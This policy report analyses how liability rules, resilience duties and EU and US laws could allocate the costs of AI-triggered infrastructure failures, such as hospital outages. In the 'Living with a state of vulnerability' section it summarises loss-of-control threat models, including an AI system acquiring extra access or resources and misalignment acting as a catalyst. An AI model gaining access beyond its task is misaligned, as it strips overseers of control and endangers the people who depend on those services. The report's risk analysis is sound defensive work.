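An invented example shows what this could involve. A careless test has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a $1 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $100 million. To make the developer bear that expected loss, a court would have to add $1 billion to the damages whenever the small accident happened. That is a thousand times the actual harm, while attorneys general want a limit of three times in the Tesla case. The sum also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the true chance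 of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the right addition would be $100 million.

#### Negligence

A negligence rule spares careful developers from liability and gives operators a reason to be careful too. But fault is hard to prove, and the rule does not cover risks that remain after everyone has taken reasonable care. Van Velthoven and Van Wijck cite the economist Steven Shavell's point that people who pay only when they are careless have too much reason to engage in risky activities. A developer that meets the standard of care pays nothing for the remaining risk, so liability gives it no reason to release fewer systems or keep them out of hospitals.

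Strict liability has the opposite problem. Developers rarely collect all the benefits of their products, so a developer that must pay for all the harm may withhold a system that would have prevented more harm than it caused. Which error is worse depends on how much risk remains after reasonable care. That risk may be small for a scheduling program but large for a model that can break into other companies' computers, and Weil has the better argument for models of that kind.

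#### Duties on infrastructure operators

A law can also require operators to keep working backups and test them. An inspector can enforce this requirement before any harm occurs, and it works even if nobody could pay for the disaster. However, the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and operators may all comply in a way that leaves them with the same weakness.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish two ways dependence on shared systems can spread harm. In a *common-mode failure*, one weakness disables several services under the same conditions. In *propagation*, the failure of one service brings down another, as when a power cut stops the telephones that repair crews need.

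Common-mode failure can defeat precautions that look independent. Two hospitals might each have a backup system with a 1 in 10 chance of failing when needed. If the backups come from unrelated suppliers, both fail together 1 time in 100. If they depend on the same cloud company, and fail only when it does, both fail 1 time in 10. The expected number of failed backups is 0.2 in both cases, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki avoid claiming that systemic risk is always more than the sum of its parts. Expected losses add up even when failures are linked, provided each loss is estimated correctly. But when both hospitals are down, neither can take the other's patients, so the loss at each is larger than it would be if that hospital failed alone. Somebody has to examine the hospitals together, but no single operator has the duty or the information to do so.

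#### Public investment in resilience

Some protection costs more than it would save any one operator. A regional backup service might cost 200 and reduce each hospital's loss from 100 to 10. No hospital would buy it alone to save 90, but five hospitals sharing it would save 450. It would also help in storms and other disasters for which no developer is liable.

The objection is that public protection can displace a cheaper private precaution. A developer liable for all five hospitals' losses would spend 70 to avoid paying 500. Once the government has provided the backups, the developer would owe only 50, so it no longer spends the 70. The total cost is then 250 instead of 70, and taxpayers pay most of it. The government should make the developer act first if the AI failure is the only threat. If there are many threats, the public service may still be better value, and a levy on developers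 could pay for part of it.

### Living with a state of vulnerability

Lawsuits can't deter a disaster that would leave nobody able to sue or pay. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) consider how people might lose control of advanced AI, with outcomes ranging from great but containable damage to human extinction. They describe a *state of vulnerability*, in which an AI system has, or could obtain for itself, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control. Loss of control then requires only a catalyst, which is a malfunction, either misalignment or an ordinary fault. They call this catalyst necessary but not sufficient.

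In this report's terms, the catalyst is the trigger and the state of vulnerability is the fragility. But this fragility includes both the powers people have given the AI system and the weakness of its surroundings. The system might also increase the fragility by acquiring more access.

Stix and colleagues expect commercial and strategic competition to push society into a state of vulnerability. They add that even if researchers solve misalignment, nobody can prove in advance that a system will never malfunction in service. They conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability eventually lead to a loss of control.

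Much of the argument depends on the word "eventually," and Stix and colleagues don't estimate how likely a catalyst is. A 1% chance each year would mean about a 39% chance of at least one catalyst in 50 years, while a 0.01% chance each year would mean about 0.5%. Safeguards might also contain a malfunction when it occurred. Stix and colleagues allow for this by recommending that a society already in a state of vulnerability try to hold that state in suspension indefinitely, with testing, monitoring, limits on what the system can affect, and emergency plans.

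More immediately, they advise staying out of that state. Whoever deploys an AI system should give it only the access its task requires and check beforehand whether its failure could spread through connected systems. These duties fall on whoever decides where a system runs and what it may do, which may not be its developer. If a hospital gives an AI system authority over every ward, for example, the developer may be unable to undo that choice.

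Sienicki and Sienicki are more cautious about the final step. They hold that anyone who claims a failure could end in extinction or permanent collapse must also explain why intervention, survival and recovery would all fail. Pointing to a severe disruption of power and communications isn't enough. Such a disruption would still justify a duty to maintain backups, because regulators have reason to keep hospitals working whether or not they believe extinction is possible.

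### Exposure and responsibility

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It was a *Delphi study*, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing what others said. The experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable each type of actor was to each risk and how responsible it was for addressing that risk.

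| Type of actor | Vulnerability | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| People affected by AI who may not use it | 4–5 for nearly all risks | 2–3 for most risks |
| Developers of general-purpose AI | Typically 3–4 | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | Not summarised here | 4–5 for most risks |

The ratings distinguish who would suffer from who should act. Saeri and colleagues call the mismatch between the two a moral hazard, because the actors best placed to reduce the risks bear only part of the harm, and competition discourages them from spending more on safety. They mention regulation, liability and compulsory insurance as possible corrections.

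The study supports placing duties on developers and governments, but it doesn't provide a way to divide costs between a developer and a hospital. It defines responsibility by combining an actor's obligation to address a risk, its ability to do so, and its causal influence. In the outage example these criteria would conflict, since the AI failure makes the larger difference but the operator could take the cheaper precaution.

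"Vulnerability" in the study also means something different from "fragility". It measures how exposed an actor is and how badly it would suffer, so a patient can be extremely vulnerable without having made the outage any worse. The experts rated "AI infrastructure providers" minimally vulnerable to most risks, but these are companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data, so their low scores don't apply to power grids or hospitals.

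### What current law requires

European law places different duties on developers and operators, in separate instruments:

| Law | Main duty-holders | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Manufacturers, including software developers | Compensation for people harmed by defective products |
| AI Act | Providers and users of high-risk AI systems | Safety, human oversight, monitoring and incident reports |
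| Critical Entities Resilience Directive | Essential services that governments designate | Risk assessment and plans to withstand and recover from disruption |
| NIS2 Directive | Medium-sized and large organisations in important sectors, including health | Cybersecurity, including backups and disaster recovery |
| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Banks and other financial firms, with oversight of their critical technology suppliers | Testing, recovery plans and control of supplier risk |

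#### Compensation

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) contains the new product liability rules, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*, a correction settled that the rules apply to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reported in June 2026 that many states were making little progress.

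The Directive makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault, and it treats developers of software and AI systems as manufacturers. A claimant must still show a defect, damage and a causal link. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* (2026) describes how claimants can be helped by access to the defendant's evidence and by presumptions of defect and causation that the defendant can rebut. A court can, for example, presume causation if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a causal link is likely. These presumptions help establish that the defect was a cause, but not how large its share of the blame should be.

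The Directive's rule on third parties matters most for interacting causes. Another party's act or omission does not reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person, even if it contributed to the harm. If a defective AI system and a hospital's weak backups together harm a patient, the developer owes the patient full compensation. It may then try to recover some of the money from the hospital under national law. A court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

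Europe therefore comes close to making the developer fully liable for patients' injuries. But the final split between developer and hospital, which affects how much each spends on precautions, depends on the laws of 27 countries.

The Directive also leaves much of a disaster uncovered. It compensates only human beings, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), so a hospital could not use it to claim for lost revenue. If a company is still testing a model internally, as OpenAI was before the Hugging Face intrusion, the model may not count as a product on the market or in service.

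#### Prevention

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, explain that the AI Act's high-risk category includes safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. People must be able to oversee these systems, whose design may need to include limits that the system cannot override. Hospitals are not on this list, although other parts of the Act cover some medical AI. The high-risk duties have been delayed and will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) in The National Law Review.

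The AI Act mainly regulates the AI systems that could trigger a disaster, while the Critical Entities Resilience Directive and NIS2 address the fragility of the services a disaster could disrupt. Under NIS2, a large hospital in the European Union has to manage its backups and plan for disaster recovery whether the threat comes from AI, criminals or a flood. DORA goes furthest in treating trigger and fragility together, because it makes banks prepare for a supplier's failure and lets European authorities supervise the suppliers on which many banks depend. An arrangement like this could help authorities notice that two apparently separate backups rely on the same cloud company.

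American states have concentrated on developers. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, including some losses of control. It doesn't give victims a new right to compensation. Bills in Rhode Island and New York would go further. Weil says they would make even a careful developer liable when its AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, unless a user or intermediary had intended the conduct or been negligent about it. His description doesn't mention an infrastructure owner who never used the model but had neglected its own defences. Unless the final laws deal with that case, courts would have to apply their ordinary rules about a claimant's fault.

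### When the fragile party is a government

Many fragile systems belong to bodies that people cannot easily sue. In the United States, a person can claim damages for the negligence of federal employees, but not for discretionary policy decisions, which may include spending the maintenance budget elsewhere. Even a successful claim has a weak effect on incentives, because taxpayers, who may include the victims, pay the damages, and the official who cut the budget may have left years ago.

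If the operator in the outage example is a public agency with immunity, the 55–45 split is even less useful. The developer pays 55, the patients bear the other 45, and nobody repairs the backups. Making the developer liable for everything gives it a reason to act, either by spending 70 itself or by giving the agency 50 for the repair. Giving the agency the money is cheaper, but a company that pays for the systems of an election office or its own regulator may gain influence over that body. A compulsory levy, paid into a fund that the agency controls, would reduce that danger, but the government would still have an incentive to wait for someone else to pay.

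The Delphi experts gave governments and regulators some of the highest responsibility ratings. These bodies may own the emergency services, payment systems and public records that, if neglected, would make an AI disaster worse. Since a legislature can't convincingly fine itself for neglecting these systems, it can instead give an independent auditor the power to test them and publish the results. It can also decide in advance who must respond to a failed test, by when, and from which budget. Developers would also learn from published failures where their own systems would be most dangerous, but so would attackers, so auditors would have to keep the technical details private.

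Some institutions can't be repaired before the next AI model is released. An emergency agency may have lost its experienced staff, or the public may no longer believe its warnings. Sienicki and Sienicki note that unreliable emergency communication and low trust can obstruct the response to other failures. Courts couldn't reliably put a price on that weakness, and developers couldn't fix it by paying money. The remaining option is to restrict the trigger by keeping AI systems out of services where a failure would need a competent public response, until somebody has tested that response.

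Such a restriction would most burden countries with weak institutions, some of which may have the most to gain from AI in their hospitals. If a clinic has no doctor, refusing an AI system because the national backups are poor may lead to more deaths than using it would. A regulator there should compare the proposed deployment with the care patients receive now, and could first allow uses that staff can stop without outside help.
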